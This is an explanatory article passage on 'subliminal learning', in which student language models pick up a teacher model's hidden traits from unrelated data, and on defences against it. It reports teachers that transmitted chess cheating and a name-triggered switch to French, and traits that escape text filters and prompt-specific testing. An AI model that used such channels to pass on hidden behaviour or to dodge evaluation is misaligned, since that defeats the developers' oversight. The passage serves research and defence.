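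Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. If the teacher and student started with the same weights, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change *δ*, and the matrix *J* describes how the outputs on the training text respond to each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by about *Jδ*. A training step of size *η* that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*. The overlap between that change and *δ* is

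*δ* · (*ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*) = *η*‖*Jδ*‖²

which is never negative. The training text affects only *J*, so it can be about anything, provided that the teacher's trait leaves some trace in the outputs. The theorem concerns weights, however, and a small movement towards the teacher need not be enough to change what the student says.

### Which models pass traits on

The theorem requires the teacher and student to share a starting point, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a model from the Qwen family. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a skill also did not transfer between model families. They trained a teacher to count letters and then had it answer unrelated questions. A student with the same base model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters after training on those answers. A student from another family scored 9.5%, against 9.3%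 for a comparison model whose teacher had no special training.

A different base model greatly weakens the effect but does not always remove it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of tests on small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students in one family preferred the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19% of students did so, with a typical increase of 0.8 points.

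Dubiński and colleagues also passed on more worrying behaviour. They adjusted a teacher model to cheat at a computer chess game, then trained students on number sequences it generated. The students cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students did so for 23.5% of such prompts and none of the others, although their training data contained neither names nor French.

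In both experiments, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next numbers, which carry more information than the numbers it wrote. A filter that reads only the finished text would not check those probabilities. With the written numbers alone, the French habit reached 17.0% at best and needed 50 times as much data.

Other results suggest the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it comes from LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt used in training and in 12.9% under an empty one. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer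 after training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

A model may still have a trait that doesn't show in its answers. Vo and colleagues had one model train the next for ten generations, using only numbers. The share of answers that mentioned owls was 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. With an empty system prompt it fell to zero, but the researchers still found the trait when they measured the models' internal activity. A company that tested such a model under one prompt could miss a habit that appeared under another.

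A student model can also pick up something cruder than a preference from its teacher. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. The students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). They had apparently picked up the topic of cats but not the hatred. The teacher's attitude did make a difference for owls and the colour crimson, so the result doesn't hold for every trait.

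### What this means for filtering training data

Gisler and colleagues also found the effect with ordinary sentences instead of number sequences. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins reworded sentences on unrelated subjects, and strict checks removed any version that changed the meaning or mentioned the animal. Student models trained on the remaining sentences preferred dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The increase was still 18.1 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and for owls it was too small to distinguish from chance.

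Filters that remove abuse from human-written web pages still work as the earlier experiments measured. The risk of transferring hidden traits is greatest when a company trains a model on text from a close relative of that model, which is common because it is a cheap way to pass on skills. The same caution applies to rewriting harmful pages. Maini and colleagues used Llama to rewrite pages for a model they trained from scratch. The two models had different starting weights, so any transfer was probably weak. A company would have more reason to worry if it used one of its own models to rewrite pages for a closely related model.

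Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each text and testing that model for bad traits. This works only for traits that someone thinks to test for, and it has to cover models that grade as well as models that write. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model learned only from a judge model's scores for the student's own made-up words and numbers. The judge wrote no text that anyone could filter, yet its favourite animal had a small influence on the student in 17 of 48 variations.

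Changing the training method may help more than a stricter filter. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained student models on worked mathematics from teacher models that favoured a particular animal. They penalised the students for drifting away from the original model, most heavily at the start of training. The probability of naming that animal rose by 0.9 percentage points on average with the penalty, compared with 3.3 under ordinary training. The students' mathematics scores improved almost as much, by 22.2 points instead of 23.0. Rewording the training data was a less reliable way to limit the transfer.

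Developers can also look for hidden traits in a student's weights. Amjith and colleagues translated the changes in the weights into words and could identify the trait of nearly every student. Egan and colleagues look for a trait without knowing in advance what it is. They have one teacher produce data for several tasks, train a separate copy of the student on each, and search for a change that all the copies share. The teacher's trait should affect all the copies about equally, unlike a skill such as mathematics, which should affect some more than others. In their tests, they found the animal preferences this way and could remove them with little loss of skill.

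But the method always finds some shared change, even when the teacher has no hidden trait. Someone then has to exaggerate that change in a copy of the model, read its output, and decide whether the change reflects a bad habit or only a skill that all the tasks required.
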